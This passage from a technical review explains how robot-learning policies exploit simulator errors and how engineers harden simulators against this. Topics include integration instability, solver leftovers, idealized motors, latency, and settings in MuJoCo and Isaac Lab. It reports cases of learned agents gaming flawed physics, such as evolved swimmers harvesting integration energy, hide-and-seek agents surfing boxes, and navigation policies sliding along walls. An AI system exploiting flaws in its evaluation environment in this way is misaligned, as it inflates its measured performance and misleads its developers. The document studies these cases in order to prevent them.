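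Adding armature, which represents the effective inertia of the motor's rotor at the joint, removes the instability. The rotor spins faster than the joint it drives through its gears, and its effective inertia there grows with the square of the gear ratio. Adding 0.00003 kg·m² raises the total inertia to 0.00004 kg·m², so h k_d/I falls to 1, the velocity factor falls to zero, and the joint stops in a single step. Any armature above 0.00001 kg·m² would have made the joint stable, and more than 0.00003 kg·m² would make the decay smoother.

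Adding armature is physically justified, since real geared motors have it. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, fitted a motor model to the servos of a 270 g quadruped. The robot's lower links weighed 1 g each, which had made the simulation sensitive to how the engine integrated torque. The fit gave a damping gain of 0.027 N·m·s/rad and an armature of 0.00066 kg·m², more than twenty times the armature in the example.

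*SKooP* (2026), a paper on legged locomotion, reports that the Isaac Gym simulator sets armature to zero by default in training, and that the trained policies fail when run in MuJoCo with that value. With armature set to 0.005 kg·m², none of the reported MuJoCo runs failed. The damping limit is a plausible explanation, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

Engines can also apply damping implicitly, which for a single joint gives

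new v = v / (1 + h k_d/I).

In the example the factor is 1/5, and it can never become negative. MuJoCo treats damping this way by default, even under its plain Euler setting, if the user declares it as a joint property. It does not do this for damping that the user's own code computes and sends as a torque. The largest stable gain for that kind of damping is 2I/h, which is 17 times smaller at a step of 1/60 s than at 1/1000 s. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* warns that many gains that work at the shorter step will be unstable at the longer one.

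Real robots can become unstable in the same way, because a digital motor controller also holds each torque until its next update. The instability is a simulator error only if the simulated controller updates less often than the real one. A policy that acts every 20 ms cannot control reversals that happen every 2 ms, but it can place a chattering foot against the floor. This may be one cause of foot jitter like the Open Ant's.

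### Errors that a solver leaves behind

So far the contact forces have been exact. An iterative solver often stops before they are, and the leftover velocity error turns into a position error. Suppose a foot should come to rest on the floor but the solver leaves it moving down at speed e. By the end of the step it has sunk by he. If the engine then removes a fraction β of the overlap in the next step, it pushes the foot up at

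β × he / h = βe.

Part of the leftover speed therefore returns with the opposite sign. The time step cancels out, so a shorter step helps only if it brings the solver closer to the correct solution.

A single error of this kind does little harm. With e = 0.1 m/s and β = 1, the foot rises at 0.1 m/s when it should be still. But the error builds up if a motor keeps pressing. Ten steps of 5 ms at 0.1 m/s leave an overlap of 5 mm. If the motor then relaxes and the solver clears the overlap in one step, the foot leaves at 1 m/s, with a hundred times the energy it would have after a single error. A real rubber foot would have stored that energy as it was squeezed, but a rigid simulated foot gets it all from the correction impulse.

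These figures are illustrative and assume an engine that does not cap corrective speed. But solvers converge poorly when a heavy body rests on a light one or when many contacts interact, and a policy can create these conditions by making the robot crouch over one foot or wedge a limb against its body.

Joints can add energy in the same way if the engine enforces them as constraints, because the connected bodies can drift apart when the solver stops before converging. According to MuJoCo's documentation, game engines represent all joints as constraints. MuJoCo builds ordinary joints into its coordinates, so they cannot separate, and needs constraints to hold bodies together only in mechanisms that form closed loops.

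### The swimmers that twitched

The clearest case of a search exploiting integration error comes from Karl Sims's evolved creatures. Lehman and colleagues recount that his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement but could accumulate errors when body parts moved quickly. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small parts and gain free energy from these errors, and their unrealistic speed revealed the problem. Sims patched the fault, and the finished simulator used a Runge-Kutta method that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step.

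The twitching fits the formulas above. Under explicit Euler, the energy gain rises steeply with frequency, and small parts can oscillate fastest. Water drag is also a form of damping, so it has its own stability limit, with the part's mass in place of I. A small, thin part has a lot of surface for its mass and would cross that limit first. Lehman and colleagues blame integration error in general, so we can only guess which of the two effects contributed more.

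The creatures that vibrated against the floor were soft robots, and evolving their bodies could change the simulator's time step. The simulator that Nick Cheney and colleagues used chose a finer step for bodies with more cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which produced the coarse step that the trick needed. The team raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its step. A robot with a fixed body cannot use this trick, but if an engine adapts its step to the motion, any policy has some influence over the step size.

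### Trained controllers under another integrator

If a policy depends on integration error, changing the integrator should worsen its performance. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, tested controllers this way without retraining them. One of their two tasks was to bring a pendulum upright and hold it there. They trained a deep network under semi-implicit Euler with a 50 ms step, then fitted a ten-neuron network and some short algebraic formulas to its behaviour. They tuned the formulas for reward, and also tested a formula that another group had published. The scores below are averages over 100 episodes, and 0 would be perfect.

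| Controller | Training integrator | Explicit Euler, same step | Semi-implicit, half the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −149 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −156 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −159 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −166 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −216 |

The last column shows half of the published totals because the half-step runs appear to add up twice as many rewards. In the second task, the deep network's published total at half the step is 761, but the maximum over the standard 500 steps is 500, at 1 per step. With that adjustment, halving the step made almost no difference on average, while switching to explicit Euler ruined the formulas' scores and barely changed the deep network's.

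Rare failures may not show up in averages. Cyranka and colleagues gave computer-assisted proofs that, under explicit Euler, the published formula leaves the pendulum spinning forever from some starting states, with one full turn every 28 steps. It has similar endless orbits under semi-implicit Euler at time steps of 10 ms and below.

This does not show that the formulas were exploiting the training simulator. Explicit Euler is the less accurate of the two rules, and at a 50 ms step it roughly doubles the energy of this pendulum's small hanging swings every second. A controller may fail under explicit Euler because it cannot handle the extra energy.

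The second task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, is more informative because training used explicit Euler, with a 10 ms step. When the integrator was switched to semi-implicit Euler, the deep network's score went from 383 to 381, so on average it did not depend on energy from the integrator. A formula's score fell from 334 to 220. This could in principle be a lost exploit, but fragile control explains the drop at least as well. When the team kept explicit Euler and halved the step, which also roughly halves the rate of energy gain, the formula still scored the equivalent of 316. The study measured robustness, not energy, and neither task involves contact.

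Two newer studies change the time step for walking robots, but both retrain the policy. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for smooth humanoid walking in MuJoCo. They replaced five short physics steps per command with a single step of about 17 ms and retrained with three random seeds. Joint accelerations became nearly five times larger, which they attribute to contact spikes that the shorter steps had averaged out. Because the policy and the physics changed together, the result does not show whether the policy learned to use the spikes.

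*GS-Playground* (2026), which introduces a new simulator, compared one and four physics steps per command for a Unitree Go1 quadruped in IsaacLab. Training with one step ran faster but never reached a competitive reward. A successful exploit would have raised the reward, so the coarse physics seems to have made walking harder to learn here.

A more direct test would keep the trained policy and its command rate fixed and shrink only the physics step. A score that falls steadily as the simulation becomes more accurate would suggest an exploit, although a fragile policy could produce the same pattern. Recording the energy in the same runs would help distinguish the two cases.

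## Idealized motors, missing delays and on-off control

A simulator that computes contact and motion exactly can still give a robot impossible abilities if it idealizes the motors. In the simplest set-up, the PD controller calculates a torque and the physics engine applies exactly that torque in the same time step. On a real robot, the command passes through firmware, power electronics, a motor and a gearbox before the joint moves, and each of them delays, limits or distorts it.

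### From command to joint torque

The policy usually sends target angles to a motor drive, which runs the PD controller. The drive's firmware may also filter the signal or limit how fast it changes. Manufacturers rarely give access to this firmware. Aljalbout and colleagues note that general-purpose simulators leave it out because it differs so much between products.

The drive then regulates the current in the motor's coils. Torque is proportional to current, so a cap on current is also a cap on torque. The supply voltage sets another limit, because a spinning motor generates a voltage of its own that opposes the supply. In the simplest model,

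torque = k × current,
current ≤ (V − k × speed) / R,

where k is the motor constant, V the supply voltage and R the resistance of the coils. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, give these values for Minimal, a 4.2 kg quadruped: k = 0.0252 N·m/A, V = 18 V and R = 0.194 Ω. Its motors produce at most 0.4 N·m, which takes about 16 A. By the formula, a motor can hold that torque up to about 590 rad/s, after which the torque falls to zero at about 714 rad/s. A simulated motor with only a torque limit would still deliver 0.4 N·m at 714 rad/s, and at any higher speed.

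Battery sag lowers V, and a 10% drop cuts the torque available at 650 rad/s from 0.21 N·m to zero. Below about 520 rad/s the same drop makes no difference, because the current cap sets the limit there. For a motor like this one, a voltage drop therefore reduces the maximum torque only at high speed, although Aljalbout and colleagues write that any drop reduces it immediately.

The gearbox multiplies torque and divides speed by the gear ratio. It also adds friction and backlash, the small gap between meshing teeth. When the motor reverses, it has to cross this gap before it can push the joint the other way, so a very small vibration of the motor may never reach the leg.

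The gears also magnify the rotor's inertia, which the joint feels as armature. In the hip drive of Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped, the rotor's inertia is only about 0.00036 kg·m². Through a ratio of 5.6 it becomes 0.0114 kg·m² at the joint, and the gears and shaft bring the total to 0.0165 kg·m². Besides its effect on numerical stability, armature makes fast vibration expensive. Shaking a joint back and forth takes a peak torque of

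inertia × amplitude × (2π × frequency)².

To vibrate ±2 degrees at 20 Hz, Tytan's drive needs about 9 N·m just to move its own parts, and at 50 Hz it needs 57 N·m. With armature set to zero, the simulated motor needs torque only to move the leg.

Instant torque is a fair assumption for a good motor drive, but a poor one for the complete path from command to motion. On a test bench, Tytan's drive followed torque commands almost perfectly up to 25 Hz, with a dead time of about 0.4 ms. But when Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a model to the whole robot, they found a delay of 7.5 ms.

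### What an ideal motor permits

A simulated motor that keeps its full torque at any speed lets a policy run faster than the hardware can. Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal, a 53 kg quadruped, to run in a simulator fitted to its joints but not to its electrical limits. It reached about 4 m/s in simulation, but the real robot peaked near 3 m/s, where the current reached the battery's 32 A limit. The team attributes the shortfall to the hardware rather than the model, but a model that omits the battery limit overstates what the robot can do, and training rewarded the policy for the extra speed. The exploit did little harm, since the real robot still ran.

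Instant reversal is more dangerous because a policy that can switch the torque from one extreme to the other at every command can shake a foot against the floor and exploit the small errors the contact solver makes at each touch. A real motor would have to stop its rotor, cross the backlash and spin up again each time. The Open Ant's jittering feet probably depended partly on instant reversal, because its simulator left out the real motors' one-step delay.

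The most extreme idealization removes the motor and lets the policy push the body directly. In the hide-and-seek game, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, jump from the ramp onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was on the ground. A person standing on a box cannot propel it this way because their feet push the box backward as hard as the box pushes them forward, so the two forces cancel. In the game, the force on the agent had no opposing force on anything else, so the agent and box together gained momentum. Better contact modeling or numerical integration would not have prevented this. One repair would be to apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent stands on.

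### Why on-off commands win when effort is free

Bang-bang control switches a command between its two extremes and uses nothing in between. Suppose a joint with inertia I has to turn through an angle θ, from rest to rest, as fast as possible, with a torque of at most τ. The fastest way is to push at full torque for the first half of the angle and brake at full torque for the second, which takes

2 √(I θ / τ).

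Using half the torque would take 41% longer.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why the same pattern appears in much harder tasks. They write the motion of a robot as

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1,

where s is the state and a the command. The functions f and g can be as complicated as necessary, provided that the command itself enters linearly. Joint torque enters the equations of motion in this way. The policy should maximize the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a cost for effort. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, states that the best command at each moment maximizes

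H = r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s) a),

where p measures how much a small change in each part of the state would add to future reward.

If effort is not penalized, c(a) is zero and the command appears only in the term (p · g) a. This term is linear in a, so it is largest at one end of the range from −1 to 1. The best command is +1 when p · g is positive and −1 when it is negative. An intermediate command can be optimal only while p · g is exactly zero.

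Penalizing effort changes the best command. With the penalty c(a) = |a|, the best command is zero when p · g lies between −1 and 1, and at one of its limits otherwise. With c(a) = a², it is half of p · g, clipped to the limits, so it varies continuously.

A bang-bang policy can arise even when the simulator is accurate. It may also be the fastest controller for a real machine, in which case the fault is a reward that ignores heat, wear and energy. The policy is an exploit only if its reward depends on reversals that the real motor cannot follow.

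Seyde and colleagues then tested how much common benchmarks favour such policies. They used eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including a pole on a cart, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid, and four learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2). These algorithms normally draw each command from a Gaussian distribution, which the team replaced with a distribution that outputs only the two extreme commands.

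On most tasks, the restricted policies did about as well as ordinary ones, which could use any command. One exception was swinging up and balancing the pole, where the reward penalises effort and the restricted policy could not make the small corrections that balancing needs. The ordinary policies also tended towards extreme commands, most clearly on the finger-spinning, walker and quadruped tasks. Training restricted policies to imitate ordinary ones worked well on every task except the humanoid.

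The team also added delays, noise and dropped signals to the sensor readings, and the bang-bang policies coped about as well as the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the robot's own dynamics smooth out the jumps in the control signal. These tests were all in simulation, so they show that the benchmarks rarely penalize violent switching, but they don't show whether a real gearbox would survive it.

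### When a delay turns damping into driving

A delay matters more the faster the motion. For a joint that oscillates steadily, the torque lags behind by

phase lag = 360° × frequency × delay.

At 20 Hz one cycle takes 50 ms, so a latency of 20 ms is two fifths of a cycle, or 144 degrees. Suppose the policy tries to calm the joint by pushing against its measured velocity with gain k_d. If the peak velocity is v, the average power that this push delivers to the joint is

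−½ k_d v² cos(phase lag).

Without delay, the cosine is 1 and the push removes energy. At a lag of 144 degrees, the cosine is −0.81, so the push adds energy at 81% of the rate at which it would remove energy without delay. The sign changes at a lag of 90 degrees, which a 20 ms delay produces at 12.5 Hz. At 2 Hz, a typical stepping rhythm, the lag is only 14 degrees and the damping keeps 97% of its effect.

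A policy trained without latency can time each push to the instant a foot touches the floor. If the gait repeats at 20 Hz on a robot with 20 ms of latency, most of each push would come while the foot is moving the wrong way.

The simulator models the delay by storing each command in a queue and applying it a set number of steps later. With steps of 2.5 ms, the 7.5 ms delay of ANYmal and Tytan is three steps. The policy also needs its own recent commands as input, because their effects have not yet shown up in the sensor readings.

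A fixed delay does not rule out vibration. If the motion is regular enough, the policy can learn to compensate for a 20 ms delay by sending every command 20 ms early. Varying the delay between episodes makes this harder, because an unexpected change of 10 ms shifts the phase of a 20 Hz vibration by 72 degrees, but shifts a 2 Hz stride by only about 7 degrees.

*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) gives an early hardware comparison of policies trained in two simulators. A Baxter robot had to swing a tool held between its fingers to a chosen angle. Antonova and Cruciani built a simple simulator with up to 10% random delay in the arm and finger actions and 10% noise in the friction. Policies trained there succeeded in about 93% of trials with one tool and 83% with another, at 30 trials each. Policies trained in V-REP, a more detailed simulator that assumed almost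 instant and precise control, failed completely. They swung the tool in random directions and dropped it. The simulators also differed in other ways, so the result supports modelling delay but does not show how much the delay contributed.

In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues improved the simulator for Minitaur, a small quadruped. When the simulator had no actuator model or latency, the trained robot fell to the ground immediately on hardware. After the improvements, it galloped at 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s in reality. The early failure looks more like an ordinary reality gap than an exploit, because the original simulator did not make the task easier. Its default motors seemed overdamped, and no agile gait emerged even in simulation.

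### Limits and filters on the command

The simplest remedy for excess torque at speed is to cap it explicitly. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, use a straight line for torque that acts in the direction of motion:

|torque| ≤ maximum torque × (1 − |speed| / maximum speed).

The motors can still brake at the full torque limit. The robot arm's total power is also capped, because the manufacturer's protection system would otherwise shut it down.

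The straight-line limit is crude. For Minimal's motor, it would allow only 17% of the maximum torque at 590 rad/s, where the real motor's formula still gives 100%. An overly strict limit gives the policy nothing to exploit, but it also prevents the policy from using the real robot's full strength. Fey and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the limits in a hardware test, and the clearest sign of their value is ANYmal's 1 m/s speed shortfall.

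A low-pass filter works on the command instead. It moves only part of the way towards each new command:

filtered = previous filtered + α × (new command − previous filtered),

where a smaller α gives stronger smoothing. If the cutoff frequency is 5 Hz, the filter passes about 93% of a 2 Hz motion but only 24% of a 20 Hz vibration. The price is an extra lag of about 30 ms at 2 Hz. The policy can also defeat the filter by asking for a vibration four times as large, so the command needs a limit as well.

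The filter has to run on the robot as well as in the simulator, or it adds to the reality gap. A filter already on the robot can also add to the gap if the simulator omits it. Bjelonic and colleagues warn that drives often filter joint velocity with cutoffs as low as 25 to 50 Hz, which changes the damping torque, and advise adding that filter to the simulation if its effect is noticeable.

A soft PD controller already smooths commands. With Tytan's walking gains and a heavy test load, the joint moved with only about a fifth of the commanded amplitude at 10 Hz. The simulator reproduces this smoothing only if its inertia and damping are right. None of these teams compared a policy on hardware with and without a command filter, so the argument for adding one is based on the arithmetic above.

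### Fitting the joint, or learning it

Engineers can also replace the ideal motor with a model built from data. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues introduced the actuator network in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019). They built it for ANYmal, whose joints contain springs that are hard to model by hand. A neural network learned from recordings of the real robot to predict the torques that commands produce, and it then replaced the simulated motors in all 12 joints. A policy trained this way beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%. The method needs torque sensors, which many robots lack, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) reports that it has spread only slowly beyond quadrupeds.

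Bjelonic and colleagues take the opposite approach and fit a few physical parameters. In their method, PACE, the robot hangs in the air while its joints move through faster and faster oscillations for about 20 seconds. PACE then replays the same commands in 4,096 simulations at once and adjusts the parameters until the simulated joint angles match the measured ones. Each joint has an armature, a damping coefficient, a friction torque and an angle offset, and the whole robot shares one delay, so a 12-joint quadruped has 49 parameters. The fit takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

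Fitted values do not always match the hardware specifications. For one hip joint on Tytan, the fitted armature was 0.106 kg·m², about four times what the rotor and firmware would explain. The team attributes most of the excess to leg inertia that the design files underestimate.

They then trained three ANYmal policies with identical rewards and no randomized dynamics. On hardware, the policy trained without an actuator model failed within about three seconds of walking forward, and a crane caught the robot. The policies trained with PACE and with the manufacturer's actuator network both walked at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. The comparison isolates the effect of the actuator model, but it does not show whether the failed policy was exploiting its ideal motors in simulation or was merely unprepared for real ones.

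PACE can also miss errors at high frequencies, where exploits are most likely. Bjelonic and colleagues recommend exciting the joints up to half the policy's command rate, or 25 Hz for a policy that acts 50 times a second, since a policy cannot command anything faster. On ANYmal, the structure limited the test to 2 Hz. A physical parameter such as armature should still hold at higher frequencies, but the recordings cannot confirm it. The model also has no term for backlash.

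#### Static friction

Friction is easy to overlook because it is often tiny. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, studied Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot with waterproof joints. They measured a friction torque of 0.44 N·m in its shank motors, compared with 0.05 N·m in those of the Unitree Go1, a common research quadruped. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the Saturn Lite motor's maximum torque. Removing the waterproof seals cut the friction by 70%.

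Even a small friction torque blocks small movements. With an illustrative PD gain of 20 N·m/rad, an unloaded Saturn Lite joint would not move until its target was 1.3 degrees away, compared with 0.14 degrees for the Go1. In a simulator without friction, the same joint would respond to the slightest command.

Hu and colleagues trained policies in three ways and tested them both in Webots, a second simulator, and on the robot.

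| Joint model in training | In Webots | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, no static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward, fell when walking forward |
| Actuator network | Abnormal motion, then failure | Walked forward unsteadily, could not climb stairs |
| Randomized, with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but managed stairs | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

The policy that did best in Webots, the second simulator, did worst on the robot, because Webots had the same low-friction joints as the training simulator. The actuator network's training data was also limited to recordings of backward walking on flat ground, because the first policy could only walk backward.

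Adding friction also made training harder. When the team used the measured value from the start, the simulated robot stood still. When they increased friction gradually, the resulting policy jittered badly on hardware. They succeeded by varying friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, so that some episodes were almost free of it.

#### Learning corrections without torque sensors

The Unsupervised Actuator Net of Fey and colleagues keeps the simulated motor and adds a learned correction to its torque. The network takes as input the last 100 ms of position and velocity errors at a joint. No sensor measures the right correction, so the network is trained by reinforcement learning. Training replays recorded torques in the simulator and rewards the network when the simulated joint follows the real one.

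The team tested it on a robot arm with harmonic drives, compact gears with complicated friction and lag. They trained throwing policies with six treatments of the motors and ran each policy on the real arm, bolted to a fixed base. Policies from the unmodified simulator and from two versions with randomized parameters were unstable, and the one from the unmodified simulator failed to throw the ball at all. A conventional actuator network and a simulator with fitted friction, damping and armature both predicted good throws that the hardware did not match. The corrected simulator produced the longest real throws and the smallest gap between simulated and real results. The conventional network had to estimate torque from motor current, which misses much of the gear friction, so the experiment did not test that network at its best.

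*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the Unitree G1 humanoid, using 6.5 minutes of recorded walking. Its network corrects the target angle instead of the torque. Learning from a robot on its feet is harder because the replay has to start with the right contact forces. In the paper's MuJoCo model, raising the body by 2 mm roughly halves the force under the feet, and a network trained on replays that start with this error would learn to correct it rather than errors in the simulated motors.

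On hardware, the running policy trained with the correction used 20% less torque than the one trained without it at similar speeds. When commanded to run at 3 m/s, it reached 3.13 m/s, while the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds. In a separate task, pulling on an exercise band with a set force, the correction reduced the error by 43%. Only the uncorrected policies had trained with randomized robot parameters, so randomization alone did not make up for the missing motor behaviour.

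Their jumping experiment comes closest to showing an exploit. The team first trained policies with and without the motor correction to copy a recorded jump, and both worked on the robot. They then trained both further with a reward for height. The corrected policy jumped higher and landed stably, even when pushed, but the uncorrected policy, which had landed safely before, now failed on landing. One would expect this if further training in the flawed simulator had taught it to rely on torque that the motors could not deliver. The team says only that the result is consistent with exploitation. A higher jump also means a harder landing, which could expose a motor error that the policy had never learned to use. Replaying the failed landing in the corrected simulator and comparing the torques with those in the original would help to separate the two explanations.

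## Choosing simulator settings that leave less to exploit

An engineer can change the simulator's settings before any hardware exists, whereas a better motor model requires recordings from a robot or a test bench. Sometimes changing a single setting removes an exploit.

### Robots that slid along walls

The clearest measured case comes from indoor navigation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) used Habitat, a simulator in which a robot navigates scanned buildings by camera. On each step the robot turns, moves forward 0.25 m or stops, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal. When the simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, Habitat let it slide along the wall, as many simulators do to give human players smooth control. The trained policies learned to press against obstacles and slide around them, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest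 real route. Sliding did not work on the physical robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

The team scanned a laboratory room in three obstacle layouts and imported the scans into Habitat. Nine policies then drove the same five routes through each layout, three times each, in simulation and on the robot. The real runs took 40.5 hours. From the results the team computed the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores:

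SRCC = Σ (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √( Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (r_i − r̄)² ).

Here s_i and r_i are the scores of policy i in simulation and in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies. A value near 1 means that policies with better simulated scores also do better on the robot, while a value near 0 means that the simulated scores don't help in choosing between policies. Constant errors don't affect the coefficient, so it can still be 1 if the simulator overrates every policy by the same amount.

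Under the 2019 Habitat Challenge settings, the SRCC for success rate was 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues tested sliding on and off with eleven levels of simulated motor noise. The best combination, no sliding and no noise, raised the SRCC to 0.844. They also used a stricter score called SPL, which is zero for a failed episode and otherwise the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. For SPL, the SRCC rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order in simulation fell from nine to five, out of 36. The challenge settings also had no noise, so the whole gain came from turning sliding off.

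The team chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies that it used to report the result, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. It changed only the test simulator and did not retrain the policies. Three had trained with sliding and six without. Their average SPL in the laboratory room was as follows.

| Policies | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real robot |
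|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Sliding raised the simulated scores of the policies that had trained with it by 0.20, and those of the others by 0.13. The difference suggests that the first group had learned to exploit sliding. But that group also did slightly better on the robot, so the study does not show that training without sliding improves real-world performance. The six other policies had also trained with simulated motor noise, which may have been unrealistic, since the search selected settings with no noise. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later adopted the stricter rules anyway, turning sliding off so that agents could not cheat and keeping the limit of 40 collisions per episode.

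### Errors that count against the policy

With sliding off, Habitat scored the nine policies about 0.05 SPL too low on average. Conservative settings like this one make the simulator underestimate a policy's performance. Other typical choices are low friction, weak motors and contacts without bounce.

If J_sim(π) ≤ J_real(π) held for every policy, the simulated score would be a guaranteed minimum for the real one. The earlier bound on the cost of choosing the wrong gait would also simplify. The winner's error could not be positive, so

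J_real(best) − J_real(winner) ≤ −error(best).

The right-hand side is the amount by which the simulator underrates the best gait. Conservative settings therefore keep a jittering gait that doesn't move the robot forward on hardware from scoring highest in simulation, but they can still lead training to a mediocre gait if they lower the best gait's score too much.

No practical setting is conservative for every policy. Low friction makes running harder but pushing objects easier. A 2 kg box slides under a force of 7.8 N at a friction coefficient of 0.4, compared with 15.7 N at 0.8, so a policy rewarded for moving boxes benefits from the lower value. Removing bounce stops a policy from exploiting rebounds, but it also makes a ball dropped into an open hand stay there. Setting the simulated motor's torque limit too low can also cause problems. A policy may request a distant target angle just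 to hold the motor at its limit of, say, 20 N·m. If the real motor's limit is 30 N·m, the same command produces 50% more torque on the robot.

### What the documentation recommends

*Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a framework for training robots on graphics cards. The framework runs PhysX by default and can also run Newton, a newer engine that can use MuJoCo's solver. The table gives the main defaults and official advice for MuJoCo and Isaac Lab.

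| Setting | Default | Official advice |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | MuJoCo: 2 ms | As large as possible for optimization |
| Integrator | MuJoCo: Euler | "Implicitfast" for most models |
| Solver | MuJoCo: Newton's method, tolerance 10⁻⁸, at most 100 iterations | Tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Solver | Isaac Lab: TGS, 1 to 255 position iterations | As few iterations as acceptable accuracy allows |
| Contact time constant | MuJoCo: 20 ms | At least twice the time step |
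| Friction cone | MuJoCo: pyramid | Try the round cone |
| Slip correction pass | MuJoCo: off | Only if other remedies fail |
| Depenetration cap | Isaac Lab: left unset | No general value |

MuJoCo's *XML Reference* says that smaller time steps improve accuracy and stability, but recommends the largest workable step when an optimizer needs the simulation to run fast. This advice works against hardening, because reinforcement learning needs that speed but is also the application most likely to exploit the errors of a large step. An engineer can shorten the physics step without changing the policy's command rate by running more physics steps, or substeps, per command. Shorter steps reduce the energy that integration errors add, the depth to which a foot first sinks into the floor, and the chance that a body passes through a thin wall.

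More solver iterations do not always make up for a coarse time step. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Improving RTF with high physics time steps*, leolamigo0628 described simulated vehicles hanging from a rail. At 100 physics steps per second, their wheels sank into the rail. A respondent explained that this system needed frequent contact checks more than it needed many iterations.

MuJoCo's default Euler integrator treats only joint damping implicitly. According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, the implicitfast integrator takes about as much computation and also treats damping inside actuators implicitly, so it prevents a PD controller's damping from reversing a light joint's motion and speeding it up. This works only if the engineer declares the controller in the model as an actuator, just as joint damping must be declared in the model.

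In September 2026 MuJoCo added an integrator called "discrete", which also treats springs and position controllers implicitly. It removes the limit on stiff PD gains but introduces slightly more artificial damping. MuJoCo recommends it when stiff position controllers interact with contacts, but warns that the feature is still changing.

### Contact stiffness follows the time step

MuJoCo sets contact stiffness through a time constant, which describes how quickly a contact tries to remove an overlap. With critical damping and the small correction factors left out, the stiffness is

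k = 1 / (time constant)².

The default time constant of 20 ms gives k = 2,500. Contacts that are too stiff for the time step can make the simulation unstable, so a MuJoCo safety feature called refsafe raises any time constant below two time steps to that minimum. Genesis, another engine for robot training, applies the same minimum.

A larger time step can therefore soften the floor without any warning. The next table shows how deep a foot sinks when it lands at 1 m/s on the stiffest contact the rule allows. The depths come from the earlier formula, v × time constant / e, where v is the landing speed.

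| Time step | Smallest time constant | Depth on landing | Travel in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 4 ms | 1.5 mm | 2 mm |
| 5 ms | 10 ms | 3.7 mm | 5 mm |
| 10 ms | 20 ms | 7.4 mm | 10 mm |
| 16.7 ms | 33 ms | 12 mm | 17 mm |

The engine may detect the floor up to one step late, which can add up to the distance in the last column to the depth. At a 10 ms step, the default contact is the stiffest allowed, and the engine softens it at any larger step. Turning refsafe off brings back the instability. The new discrete integrator lowers the minimum contact time constant from two time steps to one.

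Stiffness hardly matters for a robot that stands still. For a constant impedance d, the setting for how strongly a contact resists, MuJoCo gives the resting overlap of a critically damped contact as

a × (1 − d) × (time constant)²,

where a is the acceleration the body would have without the contact. With a = 9.8 m/s², d = 0.95 and the default time constant, the overlap is 0.2 mm. A test in which the robot merely stands will therefore miss the softness that a stamping gait can exploit.

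In MuJoCo, the damping ratio controls how much contacts bounce. The default of 1 is critical damping, and lower values make contacts springy. PhysX instead has a threshold speed below which contacts do not bounce. Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* sets this threshold to 0.2 m/s in an example for contact-rich manipulation. A higher threshold would stop more of a jittering foot's light, rapid taps from rebounding, but it would also remove real bounces from a task such as dribbling a ball.

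### Solver accuracy

Tight solver tolerances leave less velocity error for a policy to accumulate. MuJoCo's Newton solver usually needs about five iterations and rarely more than 20, so a tighter tolerance adds little computation for most models. MuJoCo can also recompute the forces from the motion at each step and record how much they differ from the solver's forces. A large difference means that the solver has not converged. An engineer could log this difference during training, since a steady rise would suggest that the policy is moving towards states where the solver converges poorly.

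In PhysX, by contrast, each simulated body has its own iteration count, and the solver runs the highest of these within limits set for the whole scene, according to Isaac Lab. A low scene limit therefore overrides a higher count set on the robot. NVIDIA's *Simulation Performance Guide* advises lowering the count as far as accuracy allows, and notes that TGS often reaches better stability with fewer iterations than the older PGS solver, although each iteration is usually slower.

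Isaac Lab's manipulation example also enables an extra stabilization pass. Isaac Lab's documentation recommends this pass only for large time steps and warns that it can make the reported contact forces inaccurate. A reward that penalizes hard impacts would then be calculated from those incorrect values.

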